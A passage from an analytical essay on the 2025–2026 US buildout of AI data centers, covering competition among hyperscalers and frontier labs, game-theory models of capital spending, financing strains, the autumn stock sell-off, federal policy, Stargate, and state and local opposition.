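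Describing the building as a race may yet turn it into one. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race is creating what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. In their account, each country takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real. There is little evidence of this so far, but Samm Sacks came across an example in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, at a conference held just as the White House released its plan for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

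## How competition among American companies turns into construction

Executives who warn senators about China give their shareholders other reasons for building. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, used his 2026 letter to shareholders to defend a plan to spend about $200 billion this year. Amazon published six points from the letter, and none of them mentions China. Jassy wrote about a "land rush" for AI customers and demand that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, could not meet. Shareholders want to hear about returns, so the omission is weak evidence of his motives. But the pressures he described would exist even if China had no AI industry.

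They affect hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), and frontier labs, which develop the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs that rent much of their compute from hyperscalers. Alphabet also owns a lab, Google DeepMind.

### What a shortage of compute costs

A cloud provider that runs short of compute loses sales. AWS added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and, by Jassy's account, earned money from it as fast as it could install it, but still could not meet all demand. In July he said that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and that he expected the same in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). A customer that Amazon turns away can go to Microsoft or Google, and is unlikely to return soon once it has moved its data and software.

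A frontier lab that runs short may also end up with a weaker next model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, using round numbers that he had made up. A lab spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it goes to inference, which brings in $150 billion from customers, and the other half to training and research, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. The lab chooses only the total, though. Demand determines the split. If *I* is the spending on inference in billions of dollars, his assumptions imply

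$$\text{profit} = 3I - 100, \qquad \text{research} = 100 - I$$

When demand exceeds the lab's forecast and inference takes 70, profit rises to 110 but only 30 is left for research. When demand is lower and inference takes only 30, the lab loses 10 but has 70 left for research. A lab that bought too little compute therefore makes its highest profit just as it starts to fall behind. Amodei said that a lab that never trained another model would lose its customers. Patel thought its profits would last about two months.

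This pressure has a limit because each extra dollar spent on training improves a model less than the one before. Amodei argued that a lab already spending $50 billion on research might do better to put the next $20 billion into serving customers or hiring engineers. Sarah Friar of OpenAI, who has to persuade investors to pay for compute, puts more weight on the amount of compute a company has. She called it "the binding constraint and core competitive advantage", according to Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term*.

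### Buying ahead of demand

AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill anyone for using them. Amodei similarly said it takes a year or two to build a data center or reserve space in one. A company therefore has to decide in 2026 how much compute it will be able to sell in 2028.

Amodei described how overestimating revenue growth could bankrupt Anthropic. If he assumed that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027, he could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He said the same would happen if the growth came a year late.

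Amodei then asked Patel whether a lab gained much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel answered. Amodei agreed there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. A rival's order is thus a reason to buy more, while the risk of bankruptcy limits how much. Amodei said Anthropic had settled on an amount comparable to what the biggest companies were buying, though somewhat less than some of them. He also had the impression that some competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet". Anthropic competes with those companies for investors, so it benefits from looking more careful than they do.

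A hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses can survive building too much, so building too little looks like the greater risk. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Dubach quotes the remark in *AI Capex Arms Race* as the plainest case for spending. Alphabet's capital spending, which goes to lasting assets such as chips and buildings, was $52.5 billion that year, and its plan for 2026 could reach $185 billion. Even so, when an analyst asked Pichai in February 2026 what kept him up at night, he named compute capacity and said he expected to be short of supply all year (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*).

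Other executives have compared the risks of building too much and too little in similar terms. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that an AI bubble was "definitely" possible. He added that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk for Meta. Sam Altman wrote on X that November that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that a shortage would do more harm. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has worried more about timing. He said in a podcast interview the same month that he had not wanted to get stuck with years of depreciation on a single generation of chips.

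In these statements the executives measure themselves against demand and one another, but none says outright that rival firms matter more than China. Zuckerberg came close in his August 2026 essay, when he described AI as perhaps "the most competitive industry in history", with breakthroughs copied within months, according to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*. But he also warned about China's power plants in that essay. Altman has called China's progress remarkable but made clear that OpenAI is focused on scaling its own business, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*.

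Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against data centers, writes in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) that "we're killing ourselves so Silicon Valley can race itself." The group argues that American companies need such huge sites only because they are racing to build AGI, while China concentrates on AI in machines, which takes less compute. The claim about China is doubtful, because its smaller data centers partly reflect a shortage of chips.

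### How one company's order squeezes the next

AI suppliers cannot expand immediately, so one company's order can leave less for its rivals. Jassy wrote that Amazon had largely sold out of Trainium2, the second version of its own AI chip, and that customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, about 18 months before it would be widely available. Two large customers each asked to buy all of Amazon's 2026 capacity in Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Amazon refused because accepting either offer would have left none for its other customers.

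Memory is scarce for the same reason. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it outside China. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix were aiming for 900,000 memory wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month as they expanded production to supply its Stargate program. New memory factories take years to build, and until they open, rivals and makers of phones and computers can't use the wafers that one buyer has reserved.

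Power and labor are harder to reserve years ahead, but companies compete for them too. Michael Intrator runs CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of AI chips. Digital Watch reports that he listed shortages of electricians, plumbers, concrete and copper, and said that several companies could each use all the compute in the world. Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power.

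When supply is short, companies have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 100 units, two firms need 60 each, and the supplier divides its stock in proportion to orders. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 100 and the other orders 60, the second gets only 37.5. Each therefore has a reason to order 100. If both do, each still gets 50, but the supplier sees orders for 200 units when the firms need only 120. It may then build a factory to meet demand that does not exist. Suppliers can discourage over-ordering with contracts that are hard for buyers to leave, and AI suppliers increasingly use them.

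### How long contracts pass the pressure on

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI committed in February 2026 to using $100 billion of AWS services over eight years. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy then cited the deal as evidence that the company was not investing "on a hunch". He said customer commitments already covered a substantial portion of Amazon's 2026 spending on AWS.

A promise like this leads to others. The lab wants to secure compute that its rivals might otherwise take. The cloud provider orders chips, signs leases and secures power because it is relying on the lab's promise. The chip designer then books factory space and memory, and its suppliers expand. Each company owes its suppliers money even if its own customer fails to pay.

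OpenAI's contract with AWS resulted from competition, and it also pushes OpenAI to compete harder. The contract averages $12.5 billion a year. Press reports cited by Jassy put OpenAI's revenue in the spring at close to $30 billion a year, so AWS alone would take more than 40% of it. OpenAI has other suppliers to pay as well, so it must grow quickly. That requires better models and more users, and both need compute.

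The companies are also tied together as investors. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) describes how such arrangements can exaggerate demand, though it doesn't accuse any particular company. A supplier gives a customer money or generous terms, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the sales encourage investors to fund more building. Oracle, which rents data centers to AI companies, plans to use financing from its suppliers and advance payments from its customers to reduce its upfront costs. Demand financed this way can still be real, and everyone along the chain gets paid if users pay the labs enough. Otherwise, several companies will be short of money at the same time because they were relying on the same revenue.

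### A game with two builders

Buntz uses game theory to explain why companies keep spending. The argument is easier to test with an invented numerical example, in which two companies each choose whether to hold back or build as fast as they can.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | Both earn 10 | Firm earns 2, rival earns 14 |
| **Firm builds** | Firm earns 14, rival earns 2 | Both earn 6 |

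The firm earns more by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, building earns the firm 14 instead of 10. If the rival builds, it earns the firm 6 instead of 2. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both build and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Buntz describes the outcome as "costly parity" and says many leaders treat heavy investment as insurance against falling behind.

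Now suppose that demand is strong, and the two companies earn 12 each if both build. Building is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because a company earns 14 instead of 10 if its rival holds back, and 12 instead of 2 if its rival builds. Both companies build, as before, but they are no longer in a trap, since each earns more than the 10 it would get if both held back.

More generally, if *b* is what each company earns when both build, they will both build whenever *b* is above 2, and they are trapped only when

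$$2 < b < 10$$

If both companies are building, *b* is probably above 2. But *b* is above 2 in both a prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary boom, so telling them apart requires estimating what the data centers will earn.

Amodei's account of the industry falls between the two. He compared it to a Cournot equilibrium, a standard model in which a few firms each decide how much to produce, given what the others produce. He used it to argue that competition among three or so labs would not drive their profits to zero. That is correct, but the model also implies that the labs build more than is most profitable for them as a group. In the simplest textbook version, three firms produce 50% more than they would if they acted together, and make 25% less profit. Customers gain from the extra output. A price war is also a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, and few people outside the industry would want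 to stop one. The objection to an AI building race therefore has to rest on harm to others, such as higher electricity bills or unsafe models.

Some executives sound trapped by competition. In the February interview, Amodei admitted that commercial pressure was difficult to balance with Anthropic's safety mission (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, 2026). In September he called on the leading labs to slow down, and Altman said OpenAI would welcome a slower pace (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which has its own reasons to discredit them, pointed out that the same companies were still adding compute. People caught in a prisoner's dilemma would call for a slowdown while continuing to add compute. But the two men were talking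 about the safety of AI models, and a company can want slower progress for safety reasons while expecting its data centers to make plenty of money.

Buntz describes a pressure on executives that the table leaves out. A chief executive who overspends along with everyone else can say he followed the industry consensus, an excuse he would not have if he held back and turned out to be wrong. If boards judge executives this way, a company may build even when waiting would be better for its shareholders.

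### Are they meeting demand?

The companies answer that customers want everything they build, and their cloud results support them. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% in the second quarter, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and 103% in the third. Third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion, and the division's operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer: "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

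Profit margins are better evidence of a capacity shortage than sales growth, because a company can raise sales by cutting prices. If the providers had already built too much, they would be discounting to fill empty machines, and their margins would fall. At AWS, sales growth rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37% in the second quarter of 2026, while the operating margin rose over the year from 32.9% to 39.4%, which suggests a shortage.

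Order backlogs are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Google Cloud had $240 billion of signed future orders at the end of 2025, more than double the amount a year earlier. However, a backlog is reliable only if the customers can pay, and some of the largest are labs that will have to grow several times over to do so. Those labs are also ordering compute because other labs are, so part of the customer demand that cloud providers honestly report comes indirectly from the race between companies.

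All of this evidence is weakened by the delay between ordering compute and selling it. Compute that earned money in the autumn of 2026 came mostly from orders in 2024 and 2025, when budgets were much smaller. Alphabet spent $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and more than twice that in the third quarter of 2026. The cloud results show that there were customers for the earlier capacity, but not that there will be enough in 2028 for a building program twice the size.

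Margins also depend on how long the equipment lasts. Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected life, usually five or six years, so today's reported profit is too high if the chips lose their value after three. Dubach reports that Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. He also compares the boom to the telecom bubble of the 1990s, when companies laid fiber-optic cable because of a false claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, and by 2001 only 5% of the installed capacity was in use.

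So far the comparison with fiber fails on the main point, since AI data centers fill up as they open. If they did sit unused, the losses could be worse, because traffic took about a decade to catch up with the unused fiber, and a ten-year-old AI chip would be close to worthless. Dubach's estimates of AI revenue now look too low. Using figures available in February, he thought the whole industry might take in $80 billion to $120 billion in 2026. By April, OpenAI and Anthropic were approaching a combined revenue rate of $60 billion a year.

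Meta fits the companies' explanation least well, because it has no cloud business on the scale of the other three. It builds mainly to run its own services and train its own models. In October, its executives said that Muse, its AI model, takes a lot of compute to run, but that they expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once its revenue grew. That is a forecast about a product Meta hopes to sell rather than a customer order. Fear of falling behind OpenAI and Google probably explains more of Meta's spending than of Amazon's.

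The cloud providers' payoff from building has so far been closer to 12 than to 6, but the payoff from their current orders is still unknown.

### The size of the bill

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to company results totaled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That would pay for about 6 GW of AI data centers at Bernstein's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, though some of the money went to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

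| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | negative |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the quarter, and its capital spending was $51.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet more than covered the shortfall by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. A European fine and a buildup of TPU systems for sale to customers also contributed to the shortfall.

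Alphabet could report a profit of $26.2 billion for the same quarter because companies deduct the cost of equipment from profits gradually. Its depreciation was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of what it spent that quarter. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years, so one quarter's purchases of this equipment will add roughly $5 billion a year to its costs until the early 2030s.

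Over the past twelve months the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Jassy told analysts in October that spreading the opportunity over 25 years would be more convenient, but that "we can fund this plan". He expects Amazon to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year.

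Capital spending covers what companies have already bought, but they have promised to spend far more. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle at the end of October (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). About $1.9 trillion is orders for equipment, energy and construction, and $1.3 trillion is leases that have yet to begin. A July count of $2.4 trillion left out Oracle, so comparing the two totals overstates the growth.

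Alphabet has promised to spend the most. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total at $1.08 trillion, with payments extending past 2031. That is about two years of Alphabet's revenue at the current rate, and nearly eight times what it had promised a year earlier. Meta has promised more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data center leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years.

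The $3 trillion is a rough figure. 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, notes that the companies disclose their commitments in different ways. Some of the money is for things other than data centers, such as Meta's consumer devices and Alphabet's and Amazon's content licenses. The count leaves out existing leases and debts, and some of Microsoft's figures date from June. Adding the commitments to the capital spending plans would count some money twice, because many of today's orders will appear as capital spending when the companies pay for them.

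Leases can also keep construction out of the capital spending totals. Meta will pay for only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will rent the sites when they open in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are funding the rest because Meta has promised to pay rent.

### The autumn sell-off

Companies that cannot pay for construction from their own cash need investors to keep lending to them or buying their shares. In late October some investors became less willing. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day after it raised the low end of its spending range and gave no figure for 2027. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, concluded that the boom depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets". A week later Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in their worst trading day ever, cutting its market value by $500 billion,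 and Amazon's shares dropped about 7% after its results.

Investors had other worries besides spending. Google's search revenue had grown 12%, below the 15% analysts expected, and Amazon's advertising and holiday forecasts were weak. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% the same week, on faster cloud growth and lower capital spending than analysts had predicted. However, Microsoft had spent less partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

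The stock declines spread in November. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Reuters attributed the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

A lower share price slows building by making it more expensive to raise money. After a 13% fall, a company has to sell about 15% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the business. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, but it has more than $82 billion in cash and securities and could keep building for some time without selling shares. Labs and smaller data center companies have much smaller reserves. If investors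 stopped funding them, the hyperscalers would lose contracted payments from these customers for compute they had already ordered.

A sell-off also raises costs for all the companies at once, so none has to hold back alone and hope that its rivals follow. In the two-firm game, suppose that more expensive financing reduces a builder's earnings by *k*. In the weak-demand version, where two builders earn 6 each, both firms stop building once *k* is above 4, because building then earns less than holding back whether the rival builds (6 − *k* is less than 2) or not (14 − *k* is less than 10).

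Strong demand makes the outcome less predictable. Two builders then earn 12 − *k* each, and a firm whose rival is building will keep building until *k* reaches 10. But once *k* is above 4, it would prefer to stop if its rival did. Between 4 and 10, each firm builds only because it expects the other to, and both would be better off stopping. A moderate sell-off could therefore push companies into this trap, which strong demand had kept them out of, without slowing construction.

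In October, Amazon and Alphabet kept their 2026 plans, and Microsoft's $5 billion cut came from late deliveries. All three companies had settled their plans before the worst of the falls. Amazon and Alphabet will probably give their first figures for 2027 with their annual results early next year.

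## What the US government contributes

The federal government has spent nearly two years encouraging data center construction. It gives builders tax relief, eases permits, buys AI services and promotes the industry's projects. Most of the construction under way in late 2026 would probably have gone ahead without this help, though some of it would have come later or cost more. One worry behind the November sell-off was that newly elected Democrats would slow construction, but most of the officials with the power to slow it are in state, county and town governments.

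The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, contrasts an American power supply that has stagnated since the 1970s with China's fast-growing grid. It recommends speeding up permits, opening federal land to data centers, keeping old power plants running longer and building more chip factories at home. The plan does not bind federal agencies, according to *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. But President Trump signed three executive orders at the same time, one of which instructed agencies on data center permits.

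### Paying

In the permit order, Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large AI projects. This support could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The order provided no new money, and everything in it depends on funding from Congress.

Congress had already done more for builders in a tax law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. Companies can now deduct the full price of servers and most other equipment in the year they start using it. Under the previous law, they would have had to spread the whole deduction over several years from 2027. The total deduction is the same either way, so a company gains only by paying its tax later. If *t* is the tax rate and *z* is today's value of a dollar of deductions spread over the usual schedule, the gain per dollar of equipment is

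$$g = t\,(1 - z)$$

The federal corporate tax rate is 21%. If a company values money a year from now at 8% less than money today, *z* is about 0.88 and the gain is about 2.6% of the price. For a one-gigawatt site that costs $35 billion, that is at most $0.9 billion, and less in practice because the building mostly doesn't qualify. A discount of this size can explain very little of the 84% rise in the hyperscalers' capital spending in a year.

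The law helps more with cash flow. For every $100 of equipment, a company with enough taxable profit saves $21 of tax in the first year, instead of $4.20 under the usual schedule. It pays the difference back later, but Alphabet and Amazon have negative free cash flow and can use the money now. A lab that makes a loss gets no first-year saving because it has no tax bill to reduce.

Some states give larger discounts. Texas exempts big data centers from its 6.25% sales tax on equipment, a discount worth more than twice the federal change. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports a projection by the research group Good Jobs First that the exemption will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. Other states offer similar breaks, so the breaks probably influence where a company builds more than how much it builds.

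The federal government supports chip factories generously. The 2025 tax law raised the credit for building them from 25% to 35% of the cost, for projects that start by the end of 2026. A credit that large can determine whether a company builds a factory in Arizona or Taiwan, but a new factory takes years to add to the supply of AI chips.

The government also became a shareholder in Intel in August 2025. It paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company, all of it from grants that Intel had already won under Biden. Intel received $5.7 billion of this early, without having to reach the construction milestones that the grants had required. Intel makes few AI chips, so the stake has added almost nothing to American AI capacity so far. It could matter later if Intel starts making advanced chips for Nvidia or other designers that now depend on Taiwan.

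### Permits, land and the grid

Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* covers AI sites that need more than 100 MW and the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. He told agencies to identify kinds of work they could exempt from full environmental review. Federal aid for less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a review. He also asked the Environmental Protection Agency to change its air, water and waste rules where they slow these projects.

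If the order saved a one-gigawatt site three months, the owner would gain about $1.25 billion, based on the Carnegie estimate of the cost of delay. That is more than the tax change is worth. But the order saves time only if federal review was delaying the site. Most large data centers are on private land, where the developer mainly needs local zoning approval, a grid connection and an air permit, usually from a state agency.

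Trump's order also directs the Interior and Energy departments to make federal land available and allows the military to lease out land on its bases. It revoked an order with a similar aim that Biden had signed six days before he left office. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Land is a small part of what a data center costs, so these sites are attractive mainly if they come with power lines or quick permits.

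Grid connections probably hold up more projects than federal reviews do. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to consider new rules for connecting large power users, according to Troutman Energy Report. FERC opened proceedings on June 18, 2026 (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). It told six regional grid operators to defend or change their current rules. They had until August 17 to respond on five kinds of reform, according to Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms*.

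FERC dealt with grid operators one at a time instead of setting one national rule. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that this approach has worked well in the past and limited litigation. The commission had already tried it with PJM, which runs the mid-Atlantic grid. In December 2025, it ordered PJM to write clear terms for data centers beside power plants. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*, PJM had to offer them a service that it can interrupt when the grid is short of power, and to explain how they could connect faster.

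These rules may shorten the wait for sites that open in the next few years, but they came too late to have sped up the sites already running. Developers and utilities are also still disputing terms. Utility Dive reported in August that Microsoft was contesting agreements for its planned data centers in Wisconsin, which it said failed to protect other electricity customers. FERC also has almost no authority over the main Texas grid, although Texas is due to get a quarter of the country's planned AI build-out, according to a CNN figure cited in Bickerton (2026), *Texas hits brakes on data centers*.

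### Buying

The federal government is a small customer for AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The full $800 million would be less than 0.4% of what the four hyperscalers spent on lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026. Civilian agencies paid even less. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year, presumably hoping to win paying customers later.

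Classified work is the most likely exception, because it needs separate, guarded data centers that a company would not build for anyone else. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in data centers for government customers, adding nearly 1.3 GW. It plans to spend more than four times as much in 2026 alone. The government has not promised to spend $50 billion with Amazon, so the company is betting on future sales.

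The military may be able to use some data centers without paying for them in advance. Trump's advisers recommended in the Action Plan that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. Officials who want computing power for a war therefore have a reason to welcome commercial data centers, even ones they didn't order.

### Stargate

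Trump's best-known promotion came on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. He appeared at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers over four years.

The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The US government put in no money. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies build power plants.

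The project began before his presidency. In March 2024 the press reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began that summer, while Biden was in office. The developer Crusoe built the site with money from investors and banks. Oracle rented it and filled it with chips, and OpenAI rented the computing power from Oracle. As with the contracts described earlier, the lenders relied on OpenAI's promise to pay.

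The first buildings in Abilene were running by September 2025, and an aerial photograph in Bickerton's article shows other parts still under construction in late August 2026. The campus is the largest project in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, Industrial Info Resources' survey of active data center construction in the state. Stargate Frontier, a 1,820 MW site in Shackelford County, Texas, is also under construction.

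Oracle and OpenAI are building a larger site in New Mexico, also known as Project Jupiter. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, about three and a half times what Colossus 2 holds now. That depends on a supply of gas, because the site is meant to generate its own electricity with gas-powered fuel cells. New Mexico's land commissioner has twice blocked the pipeline route because of water use and emissions, and Oracle has moved the launch to 2027, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов*.

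In July, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed a trade publication's view that the organizers had yet to prove they could turn the $500 billion plan into working data centers. The same Russian site reported that SemiAnalysis analysts thought gas problems could delay Project Jupiter by a year or two. OpenAI has kept adding to its plans. In August, it leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The campus equals Stargate's entire original target, but it will add capacity only once it is built and fitted with chips.

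The White House supplied publicity and a promise of help with power. The publicity may have helped raise money by suggesting to lenders that Washington would not stand in the way. Nobody can measure that effect, but Abilene already had a developer, a tenant and a construction crew.

Trump has also made promises he could not keep. When he released the Action Plan, he said the US would build as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. China was adding capacity several times as fast, and permit orders could not close that gap in the five months left in the year.

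### States and towns push back

In 2026 state politicians who had courted data centers began to turn against them. Texas changed most abruptly. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". In June 2026 he told regulators to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need. In August he stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid until they had answered an audit about their power, water and tax breaks. On September 21 he halted their environmental permits (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Trump criticized his change of course (Lee 2026, *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits*).

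Abbott was facing an election and angry rural voters. People near proposed sites complain about noise, water use and lost farmland, but the most widespread complaint is about electricity bills. When a utility builds a power line or a plant for a data center, it may spread part of the cost over all its customers. Data centers also compete with other customers for existing power, which raises its price.

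Making companies "pay their own way", as Abbott put it, would protect other customers without stopping much construction. Delay costs a data center's owner far more than expensive electricity does, so companies have good reason to accept higher power bills if that gets them a permit.

Abbott's own pause was weak. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions by regulators in the weeks after he announced it. Some went through an automated system that the state had left running, and officials later suspended permits for 17 data centers. Counties have had even less success. *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reports that Hill County, apparently the first in Texas to pass a moratorium, withdrew it in June after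 a lawsuit and gave developers a checklist instead.

The queue for power in Texas makes the threat look larger than it is. Before the September halt, the grid operator was considering requests for 474 GW. If all of that were for AI data centers, building them would cost more than $16 trillion at Bernstein's price per gigawatt, over five times what the biggest American builders have promised to spend worldwide. Most of these projects would never have been built, with or without a moratorium, because developers often request power in several places and build in one.

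### What the November elections changed

On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centers outright and four others banned those that use more than 25 MW, which rules out any large AI site. In Piqua, where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 GW, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Some of the measures in Illinois were only advisory (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

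Places that hold such votes usually have organized opponents, so 40 out of 41 overstates the hostility elsewhere. But opposition is still widespread. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. In March, Gallup had already found that 71% of adults opposed AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

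The state results could affect far more capacity than the local bans. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission, which Republicans had controlled for about thirty years. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc.

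That estimate covers what restrictions might affect, and much of that will still go ahead. Texas began issuing environmental permits for data centers again within two weeks of the election (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center in the Rio Grande Valley with its own 750 MW gas plant (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Hinojosa takes office in January, which leaves companies about two months to get approvals, so the prospect of a moratorium has given them a reason to hurry.

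Hinojosa may also settle for placing conditions on data centers. She supported tax breaks for them in 2023, and she said after the election that she did not hate data centers, only the way they were taking advantage of Texas, according to TechRadar's *I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas*. During the campaign she asked for union labor and an end to secrecy agreements. Newsroom America's *Texas Blue Wave Could Stall AI Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that no single state office decides whether a project proceeds and that local officials may resist sweeping restrictions. Ellis County, which leads Texas in permit requests, voted for Abbott.

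Some observers see a chance for China to catch up, and DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) links that chance to the Texas result and slow grid connections. A long American slowdown would narrow the gap, but China would still be short of chips. If a site in Texas is late, Nvidia would probably sell the chips to buyers in other states or countries.

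### Leading or following

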